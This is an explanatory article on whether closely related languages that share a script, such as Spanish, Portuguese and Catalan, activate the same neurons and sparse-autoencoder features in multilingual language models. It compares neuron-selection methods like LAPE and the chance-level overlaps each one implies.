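# Do closely related languages that share a script use the same units in a language model?

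## What does it mean for two languages to share a unit in a language model?

A multilingual language model is a neural network that learns to predict text in many languages with a single set of parameters. Some of its internal components are active mostly on one language, and others on a handful. For example, a single neuron might be active on Spanish, Portuguese and Catalan text and on hardly anything else. It might respond to something the three languages have in common, such as a verb form. It might respond to several unrelated features, each found in one of these languages. It might also respond to a string of letters that appears in all three, such as *que*. Someone who only records when the neuron is active would see much the same thing in each case.

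That neuron is an invented example, but real models do have components tied to one language or to several. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) lists a neuron whose score separates Arabic examples from all others without error. The score is 9.42% on Arabic and 0.01% on the rest. The study found many neurons tied to a language, but none that controls the output language by itself. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) studied 15 languages in Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta. Their rule assigned 503 components to two or more of those languages.

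### From text to neurons and features

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list. A token can be a whole word, part of a word or a single character, and common words are more likely to stay whole. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) gives an example in which one tokenizer keeps English "Spain" whole, splits Italian "Spagna" into "Sp" and "agna", and splits Estonian "Hispaania" into "His", "pa" and "ania".

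Multilingual models usually have one list of text pieces for all their languages. For example, Sannigrahi and Bawden built theirs from Hindi, Gujarati, Nepali and English text together (*Investigating Lexical Sharing in Multilingual Machine Translation for Indian Languages*, 2023). Each piece is the same entry in every language, and the model looks up the same vector, a list of numbers, for it. The word *casa* means "house" in Spanish, Portuguese and Catalan, and if the tokenizer keeps it whole, it enters the model as the same vector in all three. Any difference in how the model processes it across the three languages has to come from the surrounding words.

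The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 16 of them in Llama 3.2 1B. In each layer an attention step brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward layer (also called an MLP) processes each position separately. If *x* is the incoming vector, with *d* numbers in it, the basic feed-forward layer computes

*h* = σ(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁)

output = *W*₂*h* + *b*₂

Each row of the matrix *W*₁ measures how strongly *x* matches one pattern. The function σ then transforms these measurements, in the simplest version by replacing negative numbers with zero. The 4*d* entries of the result, *h*, are the neurons. The layer multiplies each neuron's value by a fixed vector, a column of *W*₂, and adds the product to its output. Llama 3.2 1B has *d* = 2,048 and therefore 8,192 neurons per layer. It uses a variant with an extra multiplication, but its neurons are the same kind of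 object.

Eight thousand neurons is not many when a layer has to represent grammar, topic, style and facts in dozens of languages. A network can represent more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons and letting the combinations overlap, which is usually called superposition. The overlap does little harm as long as the properties seldom occur together, but it means that one neuron takes part in representing many properties. Andrylie and colleagues describe individual neurons as often polysemantic, meaning they may be active for several unrelated concepts.

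A language model with limited capacity might reuse neurons across languages for two reasons. If Spanish and Portuguese form their plurals alike, one neuron that serves both uses less capacity than two separate ones. A neuron can also have quite different functions in Turkish and Japanese without much interference, because a page of Turkish rarely contains Japanese. Both arguments make sharing plausible, but only the first is a reason to expect it among related languages in particular.

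A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo superposition. It is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few parts drawn from a large stock. For an activation vector *x* it computes

*z* = ReLU(*W*enc(*x* − *b*dec) + *b*enc)

*x̂* = *W*dec*z* + *b*dec

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training pushes the reconstruction *x̂* towards *x* while keeping nearly all entries of *z* at zero. Each entry of *z* gives the strength of one feature, and the matching column of *W*dec gives that feature's direction. The SAEs that Andrylie and colleagues used for Llama 3.2 1B have 131,072 features per layer, of which at most 32 are active on any token. They read the output of the feed-forward layer, after the neurons have made their contributions, so a feature is a direction in that output and has no neuron of its own.

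*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) uses "unit" for either a neuron or an SAE feature. A shared unit is one that a stated rule assigns to two or more languages, typically by comparing how often it is active in each.

### Three readings of a shared unit

**A common property.** The unit may detect something the languages have in common. In layer 10 of Llama 3.2 1B, Andrylie and colleagues found a feature that their rule assigned to Turkish but that is even more active on verb endings in Romance languages. Turkish is unrelated to the Romance languages, but it also expresses much of its grammar in verb endings, so a reasonable guess is that the feature detects verb endings. If the Spanish, Portuguese and Catalan neuron works the same way, it would track some piece of grammar or meaning that the three languages express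 similarly.

A unit may be **mixed**, meaning that it has several functions and the languages that activate it have nothing relevant in common. The same study describes a layer 8 feature that is active mainly on Japanese but also strongly on certain Bulgarian morphemes (the smallest meaningful parts of words), and a Vietnamese feature that also activates on Romanian and Eastern European place names. Mixing seems the simplest explanation, since Japanese grammar and Bulgarian word parts have no obvious connection, though there may be one that nobody has noticed. These are SAE features, which are supposed to be less mixed than neurons, so such cases are probably more common among neurons.

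GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, wrote all of these descriptions after seeing the 40 text examples on which each feature was most active. Andrylie and colleagues warn that this method may favour foreign examples that happen to produce the highest values. The descriptions are therefore better treated as hypotheses than as findings about what a feature does.

The unit may respond to **letters or word pieces**, whatever they mean. One Portuguese feature in the model's lowest layer has a description that mentions common function words such as *no*, "in the". Spanish and Catalan also have a word *no*, which means "not". A unit that responded only to *no* would be active in all three languages and could count as shared, even though the Portuguese word has an unrelated meaning. The actual feature must respond to more than *no*, because to qualify it had to be active on more than 10% of the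 tokens in Portuguese text, far more than that one word could supply, and less than half as active in every other language.

Spelling is still worth taking seriously, because Verma and colleagues found that Hindi in its own script and the same Hindi in Latin letters activate largely separate sets of language-associated units.

More than one reading can also apply to the same unit. For example, a unit could detect a real grammatical category mainly through the spelling of its endings. To tell the readings apart, researchers have to intervene, such as by changing the spelling, or by switching the unit off in each language and checking what the model can no longer do.

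### The languages and how close they are

A language family is a set of languages that descend from a common ancestor, and a branch is a part of the family with a more recent common ancestor. All eight languages considered here are Indo-European, so it is more useful to group them by branch. Spanish, Portuguese and Catalan are Romance, Czech and Slovak are Slavic, and Hindi, Marathi and Nepali are Indo-Aryan. A script is a writing system. The Romance and Slavic languages here use the Latin script, and the Indo-Aryan ones use Devanagari.

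Lexical overlap is the share of words that two languages have in common or in nearly the same form. Token overlap is the share of a tokenizer's pieces that occur in the text of both. Languages with high overlap of one kind often have high overlap of the other, but *no* adds to the token overlap between Portuguese and Spanish even though it is a different word in each. Hindi and Gujarati, an Indo-Aryan language with its own script, can share a word without sharing any of its characters. *Utilizing Language Relatedness to improve Machine Translation* (Kunchukuttan and Bhattacharyya, 2020) lists *bhāṣā* ("language"), which Hindi spells भाषा and Gujarati ભાષા.

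The table gives the sentence "He has been talking about politics for a long time" in all eight languages. The Hindi, Marathi and Nepali versions come from Sannigrahi and Bawden.

| Branch | Language | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Romance | Spanish | Hace mucho tiempo que habla de política. |
| Romance | Portuguese | Há muito tempo que fala de política. |
| Romance | Catalan | Fa molt de temps que parla de política. |
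| Slavic | Czech | O politice mluví už dlouho. |
| Slavic | Slovak | O politike hovorí už dlho. |
| Indo-Aryan | Hindi | वह लंबे समय से राजनीति के बारे में बात कर रहे हैं। (*vah lambe samay se rājnīti ke bāre mẽ bāt kar rahe haĩ*) |
| Indo-Aryan | Nepali | उनी लामो समयदेखि राजनीतिको कुरा गर्दै आएका छन्। (*unī lāmo samaydekhi rājnītiko kurā gardai āekā chan*) |
| Indo-Aryan | Marathi | ते बरेच दिवस राजकारणावर बोलत आहेत. (*te barec divas rājkāraṇāvar bolat āhet*) |

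Spanish and Portuguese belong to Ibero-Romance, a branch of Western Romance. Catalan is also Western Romance, but its closest relative is Occitan, spoken in southern France, and linguists disagree about whether Catalan is Ibero-Romance. Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's languages, estimates lexical similarity by comparing standard word lists and counting the entries that are similar in both form and meaning. Its estimates are 89% for Spanish and Portuguese, 85% for Catalan with either of them, and 87% for Catalan and Italian. By this measure, Catalan vocabulary is closer to Italian than to Spanish or Portuguese.

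Czech and Slovak are closer still, at least when spoken. In *Mutual intelligibility between closely related languages in Europe*, Gooskens, van Heuven and colleagues (2017) played young, educated listeners short recordings with one word replaced by a beep and had them pick the missing word from a list. Czechs who heard Slovak chose correctly 92.7% of the time and Slovaks who heard Czech 95.0%, the best mutual result of any pair in the study. Portuguese listeners scored 77.4% on Spanish, but Spanish listeners scored only 37.2% on Portuguese. The study did not include Catalan.

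Two things limit what these scores imply for a language model. First, exposure to a language helps people understand it, and every Slovak in the sample had more than minimal contact with Czech. Familiarity is unlikely to explain most of the result, though, because Czechs with little exposure to Slovak still scored 87.5%. Second, the tests used recorded speech, and Gooskens and colleagues suggest that Portuguese is hard for Spaniards partly because of its many vowels and reduced syllables. A model that reads text doesn't have to decode pronunciation, so Spanish and Portuguese are probably more alike for it than 37.2% suggests.

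Fewer similarity figures are available for the Indo-Aryan languages. Kunchukuttan and Bhattacharyya note that Ethnologue's manual similarity judgements do not cover languages of India, so they use a substitute. They convert translations of the same sentence to Devanagari and find the longest sequence of characters that both contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. The score is the length of that sequence relative to the sentence's length, averaged over many sentence pairs. By this measure, Hindi is closer to Punjabi than to Marathi, and Marathi is closest to Konkani, a language of India's west coast.

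An earlier study, *Orthographic Syllable as basic unit for SMT between Related Languages* (Kunchukuttan and Bhattacharyya, 2016), used the same measure and reported 67.99% for Punjabi and Hindi and 54.51% for Konkani and Marathi. If the two sets of figures are comparable, and both rest on the same collection of translations, Hindi and Marathi must score below about 54.5%. Even Hindi and Malayalam, which belong to different language families, score 33.24%, so unrelated languages can score well above zero.

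For Nepali there is only a qualitative account. *Pivot Language for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2025) describes Hindi and Nepali as sharing much of their vocabulary and needing very little reordering of words in translation. The sentence in the table fits that description. The Nepali version uses the Hindi words for "time" (*samay*) and "politics" (*rājnīti*), but attaches endings that Hindi writes as separate words. The Marathi version shares no whole words with the Hindi one, partly because of the translator's choices. Marathi and Hindi do have many words in common, including *bhāṣā*.

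Slovak is closer to Czech than Marathi or Nepali is to Hindi. This difference is fairly clear, although no single scale measures closeness in both the Slavic and the Indo-Aryan groups. Czech and Slovak belong to the same small subdivision of West Slavic, and each is the language that the other's speakers understand best. Hindi and Marathi are each more closely related to some other languages than to each other or to Nepali, and linguists usually place all three in separate subdivisions of Indo-Aryan. Results for one group may therefore not carry over to the other.

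Despite these differences, the groups all have the same problem as evidence. The languages within each group belong to one branch, use one script and share much of their vocabulary, so we cannot tell from the size of the overlap which of these produced it. A model that grouped languages by descent would have units shared by Spanish, Portuguese and Catalan, but so might a model that responded only to frequent strings of letters. Andrylie and colleagues faced the same ambiguity when they found a high overlap between the shared features of Russian and Bulgarian. They linked it to the fact that both languages are Slavic, but these are also the only two of their 15 languages written in Cyrillic.

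## How are shared units found, and how far does the method decide the answer?

Published figures for the share of neurons that two languages have in common range from under 5% to more than two thirds. Much of that spread comes from how researchers choose the neurons. Each study first decides which neurons belong to each language and then counts those on both lists. The overlap will be small if the study selects neurons unique to one language and large if it keeps most of the network, so an overlap figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the neurons were selected.

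### Language Activation Probability Entropy

The rule that comes up most often is Language Activation Probability Entropy (LAPE), which Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced. It needs a large sample of text in each of several languages, in their case 100 million tokens of Wikipedia per language. For each neuron, let *p*ₖ be the share of tokens in language *k* on which the neuron fires, meaning that its value is above zero. Dividing each rate by the sum of the rates over all *L* languages gives

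*q*ₖ = *p*ₖ / (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*L)

These shares add up to 1. The LAPE score is their entropy, which measures how evenly they are spread:

LAPE = −(*q*₁ ln *q*₁ + *q*₂ ln *q*₂ + … + *q*L ln *q*L)

A neuron that fires in only one language scores 0. One that fires equally often in *n* languages and never in the others scores ln *n*, which is 0.69 for two languages and 1.10 for three. Scores are in nats because the logarithm is natural. The highest possible score is ln *L*, for a neuron that fires equally often in all *L* languages.

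Tang and colleagues keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores, then use a separate threshold to assign each neuron to languages. They set this threshold at the 95th percentile of firing rates across all neurons and languages, which is 0.515 in the largest Llama 2 model. A neuron qualifies only if its firing rate exceeds the threshold in at least one language, and it is assigned to every language in which it does. The name "language-specific neuron" is a little misleading because, as Andrylie and colleagues point out, a neuron that several languages share still counts as specific to each of them if its score is low enough.

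A made-up neuron fires on 40% of Spanish tokens, 38% of Portuguese, 35% of Catalan and 2% of tokens in each of seven other languages. The table gives its shares for all ten languages, and again without Portuguese and Catalan.

| Language | Firing rate | Share, ten languages | Share, without Portuguese and Catalan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 40% | 0.315 | 0.741 |
| Portuguese | 38% | 0.299 | – |
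| Catalan | 35% | 0.276 | – |
| Each of the seven others | 2% | 0.016 | 0.037 |
| **LAPE score** | | **1.54** | **1.08** |

The neuron is the same in both columns, but in the smaller sample it looks the same as a neuron that works for Spanish alone. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that what their method finds depends on which languages are in the sample. Theirs had seven languages, of which only Spanish and French are Romance, so some of the neurons they list as Spanish may well work for Portuguese and Catalan too.

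Including too many related languages causes the opposite problem. With ten languages, a neuron that fires on 40% of Spanish tokens and 2% of tokens in every other language scores 1.30, while the shared neuron scores 1.54. If Galician, a close relative of Portuguese, were added and the shared neuron fired on 38% of Galician tokens, that neuron's score would rise to 1.72. If the cutoff for the lowest 1% were 1.6, the neuron would count as shared before Galician was added but drop out of the analysis afterwards, because more languages share it.

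The threshold also affects which languages a neuron is assigned to. At 0.515, the example neuron belongs to no language, since it fires on only 40% of Spanish tokens. Multiplying all its rates by 1.5 gives 60% for Spanish, 57% for Portuguese, 52.5% for Catalan and 3% elsewhere. The shares and the entropy stay the same, but the neuron now belongs to all three Romance languages. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), which applied LAPE to programming languages, describes the method as highly dependent on its thresholds and reports one of 0.554 for Llama 3.1 8B. At that threshold, the scaled neuron would count as shared by Spanish and Portuguese but not Catalan, even though Catalan's rate is only 4.5 points below Portuguese's.

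Some later versions add conditions. Verma and colleagues require a neuron to have a dominant language as well as a low entropy score, so a neuron that is about equally active in three languages might not qualify. Andrylie and colleagues apply the same entropy measure to SAE features.

LAPE picks out neurons that matter to the language they are selected for. When Tang and colleagues set one language's selected neurons to zero, the model got much worse at predicting text in that language, while its predictions in other languages mostly changed little. When they selected neurons by average value instead of firing rate, setting those neurons to zero interfered more with other languages.

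Switching off one language's neurons can also impair a related language. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the largest Llama 2 model's answers to a set of questions from 1 to 10. Its Spanish answers scored 3.51 normally, 2.01 with the Spanish neurons switched off, and 2.29 with the French neurons switched off. Switching off random neurons lowered the score only to 3.35. Either many of the French neurons are also on the Spanish list, or some neurons that the rule assigns only to French also matter for Spanish. The ratings don't show which explanation is correct, but in either case the French neurons are not specific to French in the ordinary sense.

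### Rules that favour or penalise sharing

Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, ranked neurons by how well each one distinguishes one language from the others. They took 500 texts in each of six languages and averaged every neuron's value over each text. To find the Spanish neurons, they treated each neuron's average as a prediction of whether a text is Spanish and scored that prediction by its average precision. The score is 1 if every Spanish text ranks above every non-Spanish text, and about 1/6, the proportion of Spanish texts in the sample, if the neuron carries no information. They took the 1,000 highest-scoring and the 1,000 lowest-scoring neurons as the Spanish set.

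Kojima and colleagues found that in XGLM-564M, one of the smaller models they tested, no two languages shared more than 93 of their 2,000 language-specific neurons, which is under 5%. They report the same trend across models and conclude that these neurons overlap only slightly between languages.

The scoring makes this result likely in advance. Suppose a neuron responds equally to Spanish and French and to nothing else. When Spanish is the target, half the texts at the top of the neuron's ranking are French, so its average precision is only about 0.5. If the sample also includes Portuguese and Catalan, a neuron that responds equally to those two and Spanish would get about 0.33. Any neuron that separates Spanish from its relatives even moderately well scores higher, and only 1,000 places are available at the top. A shared neuron can still get in if there are too few better candidates, but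 being shared lowers its score.

The overlaps between pairs also do not follow how closely the languages are related. Spanish and French share 57 neurons, fewer than Spanish and Japanese (77) or French and Chinese (93). All three figures are above chance, since two random sets of 2,000 from the model's 221,184 neurons would share about 18. The counts may not follow relatedness because each set mixes the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring neurons. A neuron that is unusually active on French and unusually inactive on Chinese would be in both sets, and the combined counts do not distinguish it from a neuron that is active on both.

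Two rules for finding shared neurons can give very different results for Chinese and Japanese. With LAPE, Tang and colleagues found that approximately 25% of the neurons they identified for these languages overlap. Kojima and colleagues found 27 out of 2,000, or 1.4%. The figures come from different models, and the two studies count different things as neurons. For the 7B version of Llama 2, Tang and colleagues give about 352,000 neurons and Kojima and colleagues give 1,359,872, so the larger count must include parts of the model outside the feed-forward neurons. These differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap in overlap.

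Tan, Wu and Monz (2024), in *Neuron Specialization*, instead used a rule that selects most neurons. They trained a translation model on 30 languages, each paired with English, and recorded which feed-forward neurons were active for each translation direction. In every layer they ranked the neurons by how many sentences activated them and kept the most active ones until these covered 95% of all activations. At this setting, each language's set contains about three quarters of the layer's neurons.

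Sets that large overlap whatever the languages have in common. If two sets each contain a proportion *p* of the same neurons, chosen at random, their expected Jaccard overlap is roughly

*p*² / (2*p* − *p*²) = *p* / (2 − *p*)

which is 60% for *p* = 0.75. Even two sets chosen to overlap as little as possible would reach 50%. Tan and colleagues plot their overlaps on a colour scale from 40 to 80, so a pair in the middle of the scale may share no more than two random sets would. The exact chance level depends on the layer, since *p* need not be 0.75 everywhere. At *p* = 0.7 it would be 54%.

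Counting activity by sentence adds to this, because a neuron counts as active in a sentence if it fires on any of the tokens. The example neuron fires on 40% of Spanish tokens and 2% of tokens in the seven unrelated languages, a ratio of 20 to 1. If firing on one token is independent of the others, the neuron fires at least once in a 30-token sentence with near certainty in Spanish and with a probability of about 45% in the unrelated languages. The ratio is then only about 2 to 1, and the neuron could easily end up in the sets for languages it hardly responds to.

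*Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* used another loose rule as a baseline, keeping any neuron whose value stayed above zero throughout the text of a language. It too produced large sets with a lot of overlap. The absolute level of overlap under such rules is not very informative, but differences between pairs within one study can still be meaningful. Tan and colleagues, for example, find more overlap within language families than between them.

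A different approach is to select neurons by what they do. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, switch off one neuron at a time and measure how far the output of its layer moves. If *T*(*h*) is the layer's normal output for input *h* and *T*₋ₙ(*h*) the output without neuron *n*, the importance of the neuron is the length of the difference:

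importance = ‖*T*₋ₙ(*h*) − *T*(*h*)‖

Zhao and colleagues assign a neuron to a language if its importance reaches a fixed threshold on every document in that language. Importance is how much the output changes when the neuron is removed. For a feed-forward neuron, this change is the neuron's value times its output vector, so the rule favours neurons that fire strongly or have long vectors. Zhao and colleagues also apply the rule to parts of the attention step.

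Switching off the neurons they found, around 0.13% of all neurons, cut the average summarization score of Vicuna, a chat model based on Llama 2, from 26.6 to 0.37 across French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. Switching off the same number of random neurons had no effect. But the rule for finding these neurons doesn't compare languages, so a neuron that is important for all text, in any language, meets the condition for each language separately and counts as shared by all of them.

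Zhao and colleagues checked for this in Mistral, another model with about seven billion parameters. Neurons on the lists of all six languages they studied made up 0.02% of the model. In one test, they switched off language-specific neurons everywhere except in the attention steps of the middle layers, and non-English reasoning accuracy fell from 26.3% to 18.3%. When they spared the neurons shared by all six languages, accuracy fell almost as far, to 18.7%. Most of the drop therefore came from neurons that at least one of the languages does not use, or does not use enough to meet the threshold. The test does not show whether a neuron on both the Spanish and the French list has the same function in each language, because importance measures the size of a change in the output and not its direction.

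Of these rules, LAPE seems the most suitable for finding groups of related languages. It can assign a neuron to several languages, which ranking by average precision makes less likely, and it discards neurons that fire for all languages, most of which Tan and colleagues' rule keeps. A weakness is that its results depend on the sample of languages and on the threshold.

### Overlap and chance

*Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest of these applications of LAPE to related languages. It covers 21 languages in four models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo-12B, and the 8B and 32B versions of Aya Expanse, a family of models built for multilingual use. It uses 500 MB of text per language from CulturaX, a large collection of web pages and Wikipedia articles. It sets the thresholds at the 95th percentile, as Tang and colleagues did, and varies the share of neurons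 kept from 1% to 5%. The sample includes Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi, but not Catalan, Czech, Slovak, Marathi or Nepali.

Swedish and Danish, closely related Germanic languages that both use the Latin script, are one of the pairs with the most overlap. In Llama-3.1-8B, with the 1% setting, they share 290 neurons. The appendix lists 420 neurons for Swedish and 431 for Danish. These three counts yield several measures of overlap, which give quite different impressions.

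| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the Swedish neurons | 290 / 420 | 69.0% |
| Share of the Danish neurons | 290 / 431 | 67.3% |
| Jaccard overlap | 290 / (420 + 431 − 290) | 51.7% |

The Jaccard overlap is lower because it divides the number of shared neurons by the number of distinct neurons across both sets. It gives one number per pair of languages, whereas the share of each set can differ between the two. If one language had 100 neurons and another had 1,000 that included all of those 100, the shares would be 100% and 10%, and the Jaccard overlap would be 10%. Zhao and colleagues report the share of only one set, so their figure for Spanish and French depends on which language's set they divide by.

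Gurgurov and colleagues report that shared neurons make up 76.3% of the Swedish set and 74.7% of the Danish set, which does not match their appendix. Those percentages would require sets of about 380 and 388 neurons, smaller than the ones in the appendix. Their percentages for Dutch and Afrikaans, which share 250 neurons, are also too high. They report 76.5% and 59.0%, but the appendix counts of 363 and 455 give 68.9% and 54.9%. Perhaps the percentages and the appendix come from different runs. With the smaller sets, the Jaccard overlap of Swedish and Danish would be about 61% instead of 52%. This difference doesn't change the conclusion that the two languages share most of their neurons, but it could matter when comparing pairs with similar overlaps.

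Is 290 more than one would expect by chance? If two sets of sizes *a* and *b* are random draws from *N* neurons, they have *ab*/*N* neurons in common on average. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 14,336 feed-forward neurons each, or 458,752 in all. Random sets of 420 and 431 would share

420 × 431 / 458,752 ≈ 0.4

neurons, fewer than one. By that standard an overlap of 290 is overwhelming, but so would be an overlap of 10, and the standard is too easy. LAPE has already narrowed the field to neurons that fire often in some languages and seldom in others, and both sets come from that small group. A fairer comparison draws them at random from the selected neurons only. One percent of 458,752 is 4,588, and

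420 × 431 / 4,588 ≈ 39

The observed overlap is still more than seven times as large.

This calculation assumes that the 1% refers to all feed-forward neurons, as it does for Tang and colleagues, who select about 23,000 of 2.29 million. Gurgurov and colleagues write that they select the lowest 1% after filtering out neurons with weak activity, which could mean 1% of the remaining neurons. The first interpretation does not fit the counts for Mistral-Nemo. One percent of all its feed-forward neurons would be 5,734, and every selected neuron should belong to at least one language, so the counts for all languages should add up to at least that many, but they add up to 5,349.

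The comparison for Swedish and Danish doesn't depend on how the 1% is taken. The number of selected neurons in Llama-3.1-8B must be at least 1,492, because Tibetan alone has that many. With 1,492 neurons to draw from, chance overlap would be about 121, well under half of 290.

Exceeding chance shows only that Swedish and Danish have more in common in the model than two arbitrary languages in the sample. It does not separate the effects of branch, script and vocabulary, which coincide here as they do in the Romance, Slavic and Indo-Aryan groups. Separating them would require another pair of languages that differs from Swedish and Danish in only one of these respects.

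The appendix counts also show how common sharing is in general. Over the 21 languages, Llama-3.1-8B has 10,074 assignments for at most 4,588 selected neurons, so the average "language-specific" neuron belongs to at least 2.2 languages. At the 5% setting, there are 54,855 assignments for at most 22,938 neurons, or at least 2.4 each. Some increase is expected because the looser cut admits neurons with higher entropy. In the seven-language sample of Tang and colleagues, the largest Llama 2 model has 34,527 assignments for about 23,000 neurons, or 1.5 each. The models differ, so one cannot attribute the gap between 1.5 and 2.2 to the choice of languages alone, but neurons have more chances to count as shared in a sample with more related languages.

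### Mislabelled text

All of these rules depend on the text labelled Catalan being Catalan. For a large web collection such as CulturaX, software has to assign the labels, and Gurgurov and colleagues do not report how often it is wrong. Language identification programs rely mainly on characteristic words and letter sequences, which close relatives often share. Slovak and Czech are much easier to confuse than Japanese and Spanish, because a short Slovak text may contain nothing that is impossible in Czech. The same goes for Hindi and its relatives in Devanagari.

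Labeling errors affect the smaller language in a pair more. Suppose a collection has ten times as many Spanish pages as Catalan ones, and the software labels 1% of the Spanish pages as Catalan. For every 100 real Catalan pages, 10 Spanish pages are then labeled Catalan, so about 9% of the "Catalan" text is Spanish.

To see what this does to a neuron, suppose it fires on a proportion *a* of Spanish tokens and *b* of Catalan tokens, and a proportion *c* of the Catalan corpus is really Spanish. Its measured rate for Catalan is then

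(1 − *c*)*b* + *ca*

Suppose a neuron fires on 60% of Spanish tokens and 3% of Catalan ones. If 10% of the Catalan corpus were really Spanish, the neuron would appear to fire on 8.7% of Catalan tokens. That is nearly three times the true rate but well below the LAPE threshold of 51.5%. About 85% of the corpus would have to be Spanish before the neuron counted as shared. LAPE is therefore fairly robust to moderate mislabelling when a neuron really belongs to only one of the languages.

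Mislabelled text is more likely to change the classification of neurons close to the threshold. A neuron that fires on 70% of Spanish and 50% of Catalan tokens counts as Spanish only, but if 10% of the text labelled Catalan is actually Spanish, its measured Catalan rate rises to 52% and it counts as shared. Many neurons could be misclassified this way, because closely related languages presumably activate many neurons at similar rates. The error would then exaggerate the sharing between languages that already share a lot and have little effect on pairs such as Spanish and Japanese, which would look like an effect of language family in a table of overlaps.

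The rule of Zhao and colleagues would be more sensitive to documents in the wrong language, because it requires a neuron to be important for every document. A single Spanish document in the Catalan corpus could remove neurons that matter only for Catalan but leave those that matter for both languages. The Catalan set would then be smaller, and Spanish would share a larger proportion of it. This may have had little effect on their results, because the languages they compared are easier to tell apart than Spanish and Catalan, but anyone who applied the rule to Czech and Slovak would need to check the corpus first.

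Translated test sets mostly avoid the problem because the language of each sentence is known from the start. Kojima and colleagues took half of their texts from one such set, FLORES-200, a collection of sentences translated into more than 200 languages. Using the same sentences in every language would also rule out differences in topic, which can make two languages look alike if both corpora contain a lot of football reports. But translated test sets are small. Kojima and colleagues had 500 short texts per language, compared with 500 MB for Gurgurov and colleagues, and estimates of how often a neuron fires are less precise with so little text.

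## Do Spanish, Portuguese and Catalan share units?

Spanish and Portuguese almost certainly share units. There is less evidence for Catalan, because most studies of language-associated neurons leave it out. It is also not very clear whether Spanish and Portuguese share more units with each other than with French or Italian.

### An early comparison in a translation model

Before LAPE existed, Xie, Feng and colleagues compared Spanish and Portuguese in *Importance-based Neuron Allocation for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2021). They trained one model to translate from English into twelve languages, using 600,000 sentence pairs per language from European Parliament proceedings. They then estimated how much each neuron mattered for each language.

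The direct way to do this is to switch off one neuron and see how much the loss rises. The loss is the number that training tries to reduce, and it is high when the model gives the correct translation a low probability. Repeating this for every neuron takes a long time, so Xie and colleagues used an approximation. If *h* is the neuron's value and *L* the loss, the slope ∂*L*/∂*h* measures how fast the loss changes as *h* changes. Moving the neuron from *h* to zero then gives a loss of roughly

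*L*(0) ≈ *L*(*h*) − (∂*L*/∂*h*) *h*

and the importance of the neuron is the size of the change:

importance = |(∂*L*/∂*h*) *h*|

averaged over the training examples for one language. Suppose a neuron has the value 2 and the slope is −0.05. Switching it off would raise the loss by about 0.1, so its importance is 0.1. A neuron with the value 10 and a slope of zero has no importance, however strongly it fires. LAPE would count that neuron as active.

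The approximation treats the loss as linear between *h* and zero. It also assumes that neurons act independently, so it could underrate a neuron whose role another neuron can fill. The score ignores the sign of the change, so a neuron that lowers the loss on Spanish and one that raises it can score equally high.

Xie and colleagues plotted each neuron's importance for Spanish, Portuguese and Finnish in the last of six layers in both the encoder, which processes the English sentence, and the decoder, which produces the translation. Most neurons had similar importance for Spanish and Portuguese, but Finnish showed no obvious correlation with either. They judged this from plots of one layer in each half of the model and gave no number for the overlap.

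Finnish is a useful comparison because it uses the Latin script but is not an Indo-European language. Script alone therefore can't explain why Spanish and Portuguese looked alike, but shared vocabulary might. The model had one list of word pieces for all its languages, so the decoder has to predict the same piece wherever the Spanish and Portuguese translations share one. That would tend to make the slopes similar.

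The encoder result needs a different explanation. The encoder's input is always an English sentence with a marker at the start for the target language, so its neurons cannot be responding to Spanish or Portuguese words. More likely, translating an English sentence into Spanish requires much the same information about that sentence as translating it into Portuguese, such as whether "you" is singular or plural.

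Xie and colleagues also used the scores to divide up the network. In each layer, they assigned the 90% of neurons with the highest average importance to all languages. They assigned each remaining neuron to every translation direction for which its importance exceeded 70% of its maximum. For example, a neuron that scored 1.0 for Spanish, 0.8 for Portuguese and 0.3 for Finnish would be assigned to Spanish and Portuguese.

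Xie and colleagues chose a threshold of 70% after trying other values on a second model, which translated between English, Italian, Romanian and Dutch. Translation quality was best at 70% and fell at higher thresholds, which assigned each neuron to fewer translation directions. They think overly specialised neurons miss features that similar languages share. That is plausible for Italian and Romanian, which are both Romance languages, but an average over all eight directions doesn't show which languages benefited from sharing.

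### Romance languages under LAPE

Gurgurov and colleagues' study is the most relevant of the newer ones because its 21 languages include Spanish, Portuguese, Italian and French. They report that the Romance languages share more neurons with one another, as the Germanic ones do, and attribute this to linguistic closeness and possibly to similar spelling. They discuss counts of shared neurons only for Germanic pairs, but the sizes of the Romance languages' neuron sets indicate how large an overlap would have to be to be meaningful. The table gives these sizes for the 1% setting, with Turkish for comparison.

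| Model | Spanish | Portuguese | Italian | French | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 298 | 310 | 337 | 269 | 476 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 154 | 175 | 155 | 156 | 213 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 277 | 280 | 231 | 211 | 322 |
| Aya-Expanse-32B | 344 | 362 | 353 | 280 | 331 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, two random sets of 298 and 310 from the roughly 4,588 selected neurons would have

298 × 310 / 4,588 ≈ 20

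neurons in common, a Jaccard overlap of about 3%. To match the 51.7% of Swedish and Danish, Spanish and Portuguese would have to share about 207. The set sizes allow anything up to 298, which would be a Jaccard overlap of 96%.

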